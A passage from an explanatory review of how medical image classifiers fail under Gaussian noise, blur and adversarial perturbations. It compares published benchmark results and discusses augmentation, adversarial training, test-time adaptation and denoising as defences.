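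d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The noise as a whole is much larger than this. It consists of n draws whose squares average σ² and add up to about nσ², so a typical noisy image lies about σ√n from the original.

Suppose a classifier has a 1% error rate on a 224 × 224 colour image under noise with σ = 0.02, or about five grey levels. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.02 = 0.047 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is 0.02 × √(224 × 224 × 3) = 7.8 away, about 167 times as far. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.047 is only 0.03 grey levels per value. An 8-bit file can't store a change that small, but it can store a change of one level per value, which is more than 30 times as large as the attacker needs.

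| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.02 | Distance to the nearest error | How many times farther typical noise is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.026 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.047 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.062 | 126 |
| One in a million | 0.095 | 82 |

For a linear classifier, cutting the error rate on noisy images from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. The classifier can therefore classify almost all noisy images correctly and still be easy to attack.

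The gap between accuracy under noise and accuracy under adversarial perturbation comes from the number of dimensions, meaning the number of values in an image. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image when the noise has σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the original image, however many values the image has. With three values, typical noise moves the image 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. With 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, typical noise moves it 5.54.

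Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that a change in a random direction must be about √n times as large as the worst-case change to cause an error. This agrees with the formula above, because noise of that size has σ equal to d, which gives an error rate of 16%. Their proof also covers curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

### How well real networks fit

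Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. For each test image, they estimated the σ that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. They plotted the images in groups of 50, and most groups lay close to the linear prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

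The fit can be looser for a single image. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when any wrong class counted as an error, PGD found one at 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would cause errors in 38% of noisy copies. Either the total error rate across all wrong classes was far higher than the 0.1% for poodles, or the boundary near that image is strongly curved.

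Fawzi and colleagues tested a case between noise and a full attack. They picked m directions at random out of n and let the attacker choose the worst change within those directions. They predicted that this change must be √(n/m) times as large as the worst change overall. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions would therefore need a change only ten times as large. On four networks, the average size was within 10% of the prediction for every m from a quarter of n down to a hundredth. This comparison didn't include a single random direction, so the best evidence on pure noise comes from Ford and colleagues.

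For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean original could be farther from an error. Ford and colleagues found one such exception, a network trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

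Both papers tested networks on everyday photographs and handwritten digits. The geometry should also apply to medical images, but how closely medical networks fit the formula is an open question.

### Why the formula doesn't cover defocus

Defocus with a given radius produces only one blurred copy of each image, but the formula requires many random copies of the same image, some of which the classifier gets wrong. A 20% error rate under defocus is the share of blurred images the classifier got wrong, so it can't be used to calculate μ for any one image. Varying the radius doesn't help much, because it moves the image along a single curve rather than in all 150,528 dimensions.

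Blur also changes an image in a direction that isn't random but depends on the image, because it removes that image's own fine detail. A network that relies on fine detail will therefore be unusually sensitive to blur. In the scaphoid study, for example, blur did more harm than noise at a similar pixel error. If the classifier gets a blurred image wrong, an error exists at that distance from the original, but a much closer one may exist too. Ford and colleagues accept that the relationship is "more complicated" for corruptions other than noise.

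In CT, noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so it is stronger in some directions in pixel space than in others. For a linear classifier, σ in the formula then has to be the standard deviation of the noise perpendicular to the decision boundary, which can be larger or smaller than that of a single pixel.

### The same medical models tested both ways

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (April 2026) compares the two kinds of test on seven MedMNIST datasets, using four networks with fewer than a million parameters each, trained from scratch on 50 images per class. ZACH-ViT is a vision transformer with no built-in record of where in the image each patch came from.

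On average, ZACH-ViT kept 92% of its clean score under image corruptions, 23% under FGSM attacks and 18% under PGD attacks. The corruptions were Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, and cutout, which hides part of the image. Each had three severity levels. FGSM and ten-step PGD used L∞ limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

The scores below are AUCs for breast ultrasound and pneumonia, and macro-F1 for the other datasets. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages over the classes.

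| Dataset | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| Pathology slides | 0.461 | 0.443 | 0.160 | 0.127 |
| Breast ultrasound (AUC) | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| Pneumonia X-rays (AUC) | 0.813 | 0.775 | 0.282 | 0.231 |
| Skin lesions | 0.301 | 0.272 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| Retinal OCT | 0.304 | 0.255 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.388 | 0.334 | 0.070 | 0.051 |

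The 92% figure overstates the model's robustness, because several of its clean scores were already low. The OCT test set has four equally common classes, so random guessing would score about 0.25. ZACH-ViT scored 0.304 on clean OCT images and 0.255 on corrupted ones. By the study's measure it kept 84% of its score, but it lost nearly all of its small advantage over guessing.

The AUC percentages have a similar problem because chance is 0.5, not zero. A model guessing at random would still keep 62% of an AUC of 0.813. On pneumonia, ZACH-ViT kept 95% of its AUC but only 88% of its margin above 0.5. Under PGD, its AUC of 0.231 was 28% of the original, but an AUC that low means the model usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones.

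The corruptions and attacks also differed in size. An attack of 8/255 changes no pixel by more than eight grey levels, while cutout can change some pixels by far more. Matching the sizes would probably have widened the gap, since the attacks did more damage with mostly small changes. The averages also depend on which strengths the study included. The attacks were clearly much more harmful, but 92% and 18% are specific to these tests and are weak evidence of how other medical classifiers would compare.

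### Attacks on retina, chest and skin classifiers

In a 2019 preprint, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues attacked three ResNet-50 classifiers, one each for diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma, with an L∞ limit of 1/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Clean AUC | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
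|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0.819 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest | 94.0% | 0.613 | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0.787 | 30.0% | 0.4% |

The changes may have been even smaller than they look. The software scaled the images to run from −1 to 1, twice the range of 0 to 1, so a limit of 1/255 on that scale would be only half a grey level. Ma and colleagues don't say which scale the limit applied to. Even at 0.3/255, less than a third of a grey level on either scale, PGD cut the chest model's accuracy to 0.6%. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change that small, so the attack would have to reach the network some other way.

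The chest classifier was also weak before the attack. Its accuracy was 94%, but its AUC of 0.61 was not far above chance, so the fall from 94% to zero overstates how much diagnostic skill the attack destroyed.

Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs. Their better evidence is that the loss rose much more steeply around medical images, which they attribute mainly to using very large networks for fairly simple tasks. Their comparison of perturbation sizes is weaker. Photographs often needed changes of more than 8/255, but in attacks that had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class, as their own attacks could.

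In newer tests, tiny adversarial changes were also enough to make classifiers fail, though a change of one grey level did not always reduce accuracy to zero. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, attacked ResNet-18 networks on two-class retina and skin tasks. AutoAttack, in the table, combines several attacks. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, and a transferred attack uses a different network to compute the change.

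| Test | Limit | Retina accuracy | Skin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | None | 71.3% | 64.9% |
| PGD, full access | 1/255 | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| AutoAttack, full access | 1/255 | 12.8% | 36.9% |
| Square Attack, outputs only | 1/255 | 13.3% | 45.1% |
| PGD, transferred | 1/255 | 47.5% | 59.1% |
| PGD, transferred | 8/255 | 10.4% | 21.2% |

On the retina task, Square Attack did more damage than PGD, even though PGD had full access to the model. The PGD result therefore overstated the model's robustness, perhaps because the step size equaled the perturbation limit of 1/255. On chest X-rays with several possible findings, PGD at 1/255 lowered the AUC from 0.71 to 0.23.

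These classifiers were also fairly weak on clean images, but stronger ones fail too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five MedMNIST datasets of 32 × 32 pixel images. Their ordinary networks reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% on pathology slides and 82.9% on OCT. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the accuracy of every ordinary network fell to about zero.

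### One weakness or two?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". In their view, if random noise sometimes causes errors, the set of misclassified images is so large that, in a space with so many dimensions, some of them must lie very close to the original image. These nearby errors are adversarial examples. If the network made no errors in noise, the nearest error would have to be much farther away.

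They also tested several published defences that had seemed to stop attacks. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only hid the gradient from the attacker and left the errors in place. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, which fits a shared cause. Noise is therefore an easy check on any new defence against small attacks, though the digit network shows that a real improvement can fail it.

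Mouton and colleagues give medical evidence for a different kind of shared cause. They altered each training image by at most 4/255 so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a radiologist, these would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on these images reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on the original pathology test set, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

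Medical images therefore contain faint patterns that people can't interpret but that help predict the diagnosis. An attacker can reverse these patterns with a tiny change, and Mouton and colleagues argue that common corruptions disrupt them too. Networks they trained to resist attacks did better on corrupted images in four of the five datasets. But this training can also change other things about a network, so the result doesn't prove that these patterns caused the original failures.

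The opposing view is that robustness to noise and blur is separate from adversarial robustness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained a ResNet-18 on photographs with ten kinds of common fault, including Gaussian noise and defocus blur. The network kept 97% of its clean accuracy on those faults, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Under a white-box PGD attack, the specially trained network kept 1% and the ordinary one 0%. They found that training on adversarial examples left average robustness to the ten faults unchanged, although robustness to noise and blur improved while robustness to contrast and colour changes got worse.

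They conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but the geometry predicts much the same result. Suppose training on noise cuts the error rate from 19% to 4%, roughly what their scores for Gaussian noise imply. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on their scale of −1 to 1, the linear formula then gives a distance to the nearest error of about 0.18 before training and 0.35 after. Their weakest attack changed each value by up to 0.01, which for a 224 × 224 colour image is an L2 size of up to 3.9, far more than either distance. The training could therefore have doubled the distance to the nearest error without making the network any harder to attack at that strength.

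Model rankings give some support for testing the two kinds of robustness separately. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, ZACH-ViT had the best average rank of the four networks under corruptions, and ABMIL was third. Under PGD, ABMIL came first and ZACH-ViT second. But all four networks were so weak under PGD that ABMIL's lead often meant little. On OCT, for instance, ABMIL scored 0.040 and ZACH-ViT 0.011, both far below chance. Under FGSM, ZACH-ViT ranked ahead of ABMIL, as it did under corruptions, so the rankings are mixed evidence that the two kinds of robustness differ.

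The case that natural and adversarial errors share a cause is strong for Gaussian noise but much weaker for defocus blur, where the geometric argument gives no prediction. Even for noise, one test can't replace the other. A developer who knows that a classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong can expect an attacker to fool it, but a classifier that fails under attack may still be very accurate on noisy images.

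### Probabilistic robustness

Some researchers use a measure between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, from July 2026, keeps the size limit of an adversarial test but asks what share of the changes within it the classifier survives. For an image x with correct label y and a size limit γ,

R(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

where f is the classifier and δ is a random change no larger than γ. If the classifier gets 1% of the changed copies wrong, R is 99%, whereas the adversarial test counts the image as a failure. R is more useful than a plain yes or no when some risk is acceptable and nobody is choosing the changes on purpose.

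The study tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, which has nine classes of bowel tissue. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images was 90.7%, and ResNet-50's was higher.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Motion blur did the most harm, and ResNet-18 lost about 25 points under defocus. ResNet-50 did about six points better under defocus and five points better under one of two brightness changes, but the two networks were almost equal under motion blur and colour saturation. ResNet-50's higher clean accuracy therefore did not reliably predict its robustness. The formula counts only correct answers, so images that a network already gets wrong without corruption also lower its score.

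Probabilistic robustness depends heavily on how the random changes are chosen. Defocus is not itself random, so the blur strength has to be drawn at random, and including more severe blur would lower the score. In practice, the score for defocus is close to ordinary accuracy averaged over a range of blur strengths. Using it to predict performance in a clinic would require the range of blur that the clinic's equipment produces.

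*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that changes within a numerical size limit may not resemble the ways real X-rays vary. Its attack adjusts the text input of an image generator until the generated X-ray misleads the classifier. It still searches for the worst case, but among plausible X-rays rather than all small pixel changes.

### Which threat is likelier in a hospital?

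Noise and blur can occur without any wrongdoing, while an adversarial attack requires someone with a motive, access to the image before the classifier processes it, and a way to compute the change. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* argues that realistic failures are more likely to come from noise, blur, compression and changes of scanner than from optimised white-box attacks. This is surely right for a hospital that takes its own images to diagnose its own patients.

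Insurance fraud could give a provider a financial motive to attack a classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) note that medical fraud is already common in the United States and cite an estimate of up to $272 billion for 2011. Some providers "upcode", choosing the diagnosis or procedure codes that pay the most. Insurers often demand a test result as proof, and Finlayson and colleagues expect them to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation as well. A dishonest provider could then alter a scan so that the algorithm confirms a disease the patient doesn't have.

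Submitting another patient's scan would be simpler than perturbing one, but software might detect the swap, because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial perturbation keeps those identifying features. Finlayson and colleagues also worry about drug trials that use an algorithm's reading of scans to judge whether a treatment works. A company could profit by altering the scans slightly to make its drug look better, since the median cancer drug in one study had earned $1.67 billion within about four years of approval.

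These cases were hypothetical. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, repeats an insurance example from their work that was also hypothetical. The cases show a motive and an opportunity, but not how often anyone acts on them. Some features of medical imaging would help an attacker. Hospitals take images in standard positions, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes of angle or lighting. Many classifiers start from the same few pretrained networks, which makes it easier to prepare an attack on a similar model. When experts disagree about a borderline image, it is also hard to recognise a wrong output as tampering.

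Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. Dong and colleagues found that an attack built on another model and transferred to the retina classifier cut its accuracy to 47.5% at a perturbation size of 1/255, which was still far higher than under an attack with full access. At 8/255, still a small change, accuracy fell to 10.4%. Detection looks more promising. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on their networks' internal features, and the best ones separated attacked from clean images with an AUC above 0.98. But they didn't test attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, which a determined attacker would try.

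Ordinary noise could also help a fraudster who doesn't know how to compute an adversarial perturbation. If a classifier gives the profitable wrong answer on 1% of noisy photographs of a patient's eye, someone who keeps taking photographs will get that answer after about 100 attempts on average, provided that the noise differs each time. A borderline case could take far fewer. An insurer that pays claims based on images chosen by the claimant therefore has reason to care about rare errors that a screening clinic could accept.

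## Can training make classifiers robust to noise and blur?

Training on noisy or blurred images can recover much of the accuracy that a classifier loses on such images. The benefit is largest for the types of degradation in the training set and often small for others. Developers can also train on adversarial perturbations, adjust the network as new images arrive, or clean up each image before the network classifies it.

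### Augmentation, step by step

Augmentation means altering training images so that the network learns to cope with such changes. Di Salvo and colleagues provide software that does this with the corruptions in MedMNIST-C. Whenever an image comes up in training, the software takes four steps:

1. It picks one corruption at random from the list for that kind of image. "No corruption" is also on the list.
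2. It draws a strength at random from the range between severity levels 1 and 5.
3. It alters the image.
4. It keeps the original diagnosis as the label.

There are 13 possible corruptions for chest X-rays, so each image has a 1 in 14 chance of staying clean, a 4 in 14 chance of getting some kind of noise, and only a 1 in 14 chance of being blurred. A developer mainly worried about blur would need to make it more likely.

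Keeping the label of a degraded training image makes sense as long as the image still contains the evidence for it. If blur has completely erased a crack, training with the label "fracture" raises the network's fracture score for blurred bones in general. That may be statistically correct, but it also produces false alarms.

Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with several kinds of augmentation and measured its AUC (multiplied by 100 here) on the corrupted test images. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, while CutMix swaps patches between images. RandAugment applies general-purpose changes, such as to contrast, brightness or sharpness, with the same strength ranges for every kind of image.

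| Training | Average AUC on corrupted images | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 84.1 | |
| CutMix | 85.1 | 1.0 |
| MixUp | 86.8 | 2.7 |
| RandAugment | 88.0 | 3.9 |
| MedMNIST-C corruptions, tested on families left out of training | 88.1 | 4.0 |
| MedMNIST-C corruptions, tested on the same corruptions | 93.3 | 9.2 |

The 4.0-point result comes from sorting the corruptions into five families (digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific) and testing the network on a family it had not seen in training. This is the fairer figure because faults in clinical images don't come from the benchmark's code, and a network can score well on the benchmark's defocus by learning the look of its kernel. More than half of the 9.2-point gain depended on training with the tested kind of fault. Without that advantage, training with the medical corruptions did no better on average than RandAugment, beating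 it on five datasets, losing on six and tying on one.

Even the 4.0 points may be slightly too high for blur. Pixelation belongs to the digital family, so a network that had never seen blur could still have trained on images without fine detail. On the other hand, RandAugment had an advantage on the colour family because it changes brightness and contrast itself. The 9.2 points still matter to a developer who knows which faults the equipment produces and can simulate them well.

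Unlike these averages, the retinal results of Zhang and colleagues separate noise from blur. Training on simulated faults removed nearly all of the drop in their method's score from blur, but only about a third of the drop from noise. The score on clean photographs rose slightly, so augmentation doesn't always reduce accuracy on clean images.

Corrupting a fairly small share of the training images may be enough to make a classifier more robust. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* trained a ResNet-18 on tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the share that was corrupted. With no blurred images in training, the network scored about 20% on photographs blurred with σ = 2 pixels. With 10–20% of the training images blurred, it scored above 80%. Gaussian noise gave a similar pattern, with most of the improvement achieved once 5–10% of the training images were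 noisy. Accuracy on clean images changed little at these shares but fell as strongly blurred images came to make up most of the training set. These are best-case results because the test images had the same type and strength of corruption as the training images.

### What noise training does for blur

Ford and colleagues showed in 2019 that the benefit of training with noise can be narrow. They compared an ordinary InceptionV3 network on ImageNet with one trained on photographs with added Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy on images corrupted in memory, averaged over five severity levels.

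| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | +27.2 |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | +28.8 |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | +13.0 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | +3.1 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% | +1.4 |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.0 |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | −6.2 |

The gain carried over fully to shot noise, which looks much like Gaussian noise, but barely to defocus. The gain on glass blur was in between, probably because glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing them. Accuracy on clean photographs fell slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2%. The loss was larger under fog. At the strongest fog, the noise-trained network scored 39.6% and the ordinary one 51.0%.

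A little calculus helps to explain the poor transfer. If L is the network's loss on an image x, its average loss over many copies with weak Gaussian noise is approximately

L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

The slope's effects cancel out between upward and downward changes, so only the effect of curvature remains. Training on noise therefore adds a penalty on curvature, which *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) also finds. Blur moves each image far in one particular direction, but the penalty is spread equally over all 150,528 directions in pixel space, so it does little about any one of them. The formula holds only for weak noise, so this is at best part of the explanation.

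Training on noise probably lowers accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images for a different reason. A network becomes robust to noise partly by ignoring faint patterns, but in a low-contrast image the useful patterns are faint too. This side effect would be serious in medicine, where many lesions differ only slightly from the surrounding tissue.

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, also gain robustness mainly to the kind of fault they are trained on. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tuned some of these networks on Gaussian blur and others on Gaussian noise. Each group improved on its own fault, and tuning on stronger faults helped more. The study describes the robustness gained from one family of faults as "not transferrable, though not harmful" to others, whereas Ford and colleagues found a worse effect on fog and contrast.

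Researchers have also tried to reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images. Wiemann and colleagues alternate between clean and noisy data and scale each noisy update to the size of the clean ones, so that the noise doesn't dominate. They report better performance on clean, noisy and unfamiliar images with almost no extra computation. Results also depend on how much of the network the developer trains. *Noise Injection* (2025) adds four kinds of noise to its training images, but it freezes a ResNet-50's feature layers and trains only the last 174,000 parameters. This can change how much weight the network gives to each feature, but it can't make the early filters less sensitive to noise.

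### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly after they have been altered to mislead it. Each training step searches for the small change δ to an image x that most increases the loss, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on x + δ. The network's weaknesses determine the changes, so the developer doesn't have to simulate any particular image fault.

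Ford and colleagues compared it with noise training on CIFAR-10-C. The noise-trained network in the table saw noise with σ up to 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 81.5% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 77.2% | 82.8% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
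| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |

Noise training worked better than adversarial training on noise, and adversarial training worked better on every kind of blur, but neither beat the ordinary network on defocus. The adversarially trained network was less accurate to begin with. With the mildest fog, which hardly affected the ordinary network, it scored 86.8%, compared with the ordinary network's 94.9%. Defocus lowered its score by only a few points from 86.8%, so its accuracy was steadier than the ordinary network's but no higher. Reporting only the drop from clean accuracy would have made it look like the best choice for defocus.

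Mouton and colleagues tested networks on medical images with MedMNIST-C corruptions. The networks had been trained on adversarial attacks of up to 4/255 but not on these corruptions, so the test measures robustness to unforeseen corruptions.

| Dataset | Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Pathology slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
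| Retinal OCT | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal OCT | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The OCT network's score rose from near chance (25%) to a fairly useful level. Mouton and colleagues average their results over all the corruptions, so the separate gains for noise and blur are unknown. But MedMNIST-C adds no noise to pathology slides, so the 21-point gain there must have come from blur, colour changes and other corruptions. On the pneumonia X-rays, adversarial training didn't help with corruption at all.

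Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how many of a clinic's images are poor. On pathology slides, it lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on clean images and raised it by 20.9 on corrupted ones. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than 12.5/(12.5 + 20.9), or 37%, of the images were as bad as the benchmark's corrupted images. For OCT, the threshold is 24%. The Portuguese laboratory described earlier found serious faults in 3.5% of its slides, so adversarial training of this kind would probably lower overall accuracy there. It also takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

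Some methods try to keep the benefit with fewer drawbacks. AugMix applies several chains of simple alterations to each training image, blends the results, and penalises the network when its outputs for the different versions disagree. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) add a copy altered to fool the network to that comparison. They report high accuracy on clean images and better resistance to such attacks on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound. They tested natural faults by changing contrast, so their results give no direct evidence on noise or blur.

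### Adapting the network to new images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a finished network with unlabelled images from the place where it is in use. The simplest version recomputes the batch normalisation statistics, as described in the section on why noise and blur mislead a network. TENT goes further and also adjusts the scale and shift that follow each normalisation, to reduce the entropy of the network's outputs:

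H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the predicted probability of each class. Entropy is low when the network is confident: it is 0.67 for a prediction of 60% against 40%, and 0.20 for 95% against 5%. TENT therefore pushes the network towards more confident predictions, whether or not they are right.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* measured the gains on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 200 images. New statistics alone raised accuracy by 26 points on noise and 14 on blur, and TENT raised it by 28 and 15. Both methods slightly lowered accuracy under the mildest defocus, where the network was already at least 90% accurate and there was little to correct. Across six corruptions, the unadapted network averaged 68.5% accuracy. New statistics raised the average to 82.3% with 32 images per batch and only a little further, to 83.6%, with 512.

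These batches contained a mixture of classes and a single fault at a single strength. *CF-NODE* (2026), which studies diabetic retinopathy, notes that images in a clinic often arrive one at a time and from different cameras. It adds that lowering entropy may reinforce a confident but wrong grade. A batch from a screening clinic might also contain almost no disease, so its statistics would reflect the patients as well as the camera.

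There is little medical evidence on noise and blur specifically. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared twenty methods for outlining structures across seven kinds of imaging. No method was best everywhere, and several did much worse when the images came from very different hospitals or devices.

How much adaptation helps can depend as much on the task as on the type of corruption. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) adapted three small vision-language models to corrupted non-medical images. In classification, the models gained 33 to 41 points under Gaussian noise and 21 to 36 under defocus, closing at least three quarters of the gap in each case. On multiple-choice questions, every model's score changed by less than one point under either corruption. A hospital that uses such a model to answer questions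 about scans can't assume that a method that works for classification will help.

Unlike augmentation during training, test-time augmentation leaves the network unchanged and averages its outputs over several altered copies of the image. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* found that it usually lowered accuracy on medical images, by as much as 31.6 points for a ResNet-18 on pathology slides. The largest gain was 1.6 points, on skin images.

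### Restoring the image first

Denoising or deblurring an image before classification doesn't require retraining the classifier. The restored image is computed from the degraded one, so it can't contain more information about the patient, but it can present the remaining information in a form that the classifier handles better.

Denoising can remove a lesion. Suppose 10% of the sharp images consistent with a noisy one show a dark crack of brightness 90, and the other 90% show intact bone of brightness 150. A denoiser trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 150 = 144, and the crack almost disappears. A generative model that picks one plausible image avoids this smoothing, but it will show either intact bone or a clear crack, and in some patients it will be wrong.

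Deblurring can also amplify noise. Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels by a factor of about 140. Restoring that contrast amplifies any noise at the same frequency by the same factor. Where defocus blur has removed a frequency entirely, a network can only fill in the missing detail based on its training images.

In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) tested a denoiser on CT scans of stroke patients. They added simulated shot noise at five strengths, then ran the same ResNet-18 on the noisy slices and on denoised copies. Noise strength is given by λ, the average photon count in a white pixel, so a low λ means strong noise. The main test set had 809 slices from 10 patients, and a second set came from 52 other patients.

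| λ | AUC, noisy | AUC, denoised | AUC on second set, noisy | AUC on second set, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| 5 | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.750 | 0.616 |
| 10 | 0.938 | 0.691 | 0.728 | 0.486 |
| 20 | 0.939 | 0.662 | 0.716 | 0.471 |
| 40 | 0.922 | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.464 |

The denoiser helped the classifier slightly, if at all, at the strongest noise and made it perform worse at every other noise level. Between λ = 1 and λ = 40, the denoised scans became much closer to the originals (PSNR rose from 22 to 41 decibels), but the classifier did worse and worse on them. At λ = 5, with the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 31 noisy slices that showed stroke damage but missed all 31 after denoising.

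Ghosal and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the denoiser removed the lesions. The second set suggests another cause, because the classifier had an AUC of only 0.468 on the original scans, with no added noise. That was about the same as on the well-denoised ones. The classifier's training history is lost, but it may have been trained on noisy scans and therefore performed poorly on clean ones, including those the denoiser had successfully cleaned.

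They also trained new classifiers on the noisy slices, starting from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. This augmentation alone kept the AUC between 0.923 and 0.929 at all five noise strengths. Adding a denoiser and training it together with the classifier brought no reliable improvement, although with only 10 test patients, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

Comparable tests of diagnosis are harder to find for blur. *A Unified Low-level Foundation Model for Enhancing Pathology Image Quality* (2025) tested a restoration model on 18 deblurring and 18 denoising tasks, but scored its output by similarity to the original images. The stroke results show that such scores can reveal little about diagnosis. The paper also warns that too much smoothing or unnatural texture can reduce diagnostic accuracy.

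Researchers call invented structures hallucinations. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, treats them as a new kind of artefact. Doctors can often recognise a streak or a ghost as an imaging error, but a hallucination can look like anatomy. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday et al. (2026) developed an algorithm that deliberately provokes hallucinations in advanced MRI software. Restoration before classification therefore needs its own test on images with known lesions, and doctors should still have access to the original image.

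### Faults nobody foresaw

If a developer expects both noise and blur, the best-supported choice is to train on both, at the strengths the equipment produces. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend targeted training for fracture detection. Recomputing normalisation statistics can also help with both faults, but mainly when the network uses batch normalisation and the clinic has a batch of similar images. Adversarial training is worth considering where poor images are common and hard to simulate well.

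Training can give some protection against unforeseen faults, as the 4.0-point gain on held-out families and the OCT results under adversarial training show, but it can't guarantee protection. Noise training helped Ford and colleagues' network with shot noise but made it worse in fog, and saving the noisy images as JPEGs removed most of the benefit. A developer can roughly estimate the risk by leaving out one family of faults at a time, as Di Salvo and colleagues did, and checking for losses as well as gains, though this only tests faults that someone has thought to simulate.

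## Do simulated noise and blur predict failure on real clinical images?

Most of the accuracy losses in the previous sections came from noise and blur that researchers added to good images in software. A classifier that fails on those images might still work on images with a scanner's real noise and blur, or it might do even worse. The studies that checked suggest that simulation usually predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but is a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier will lose in a clinic.

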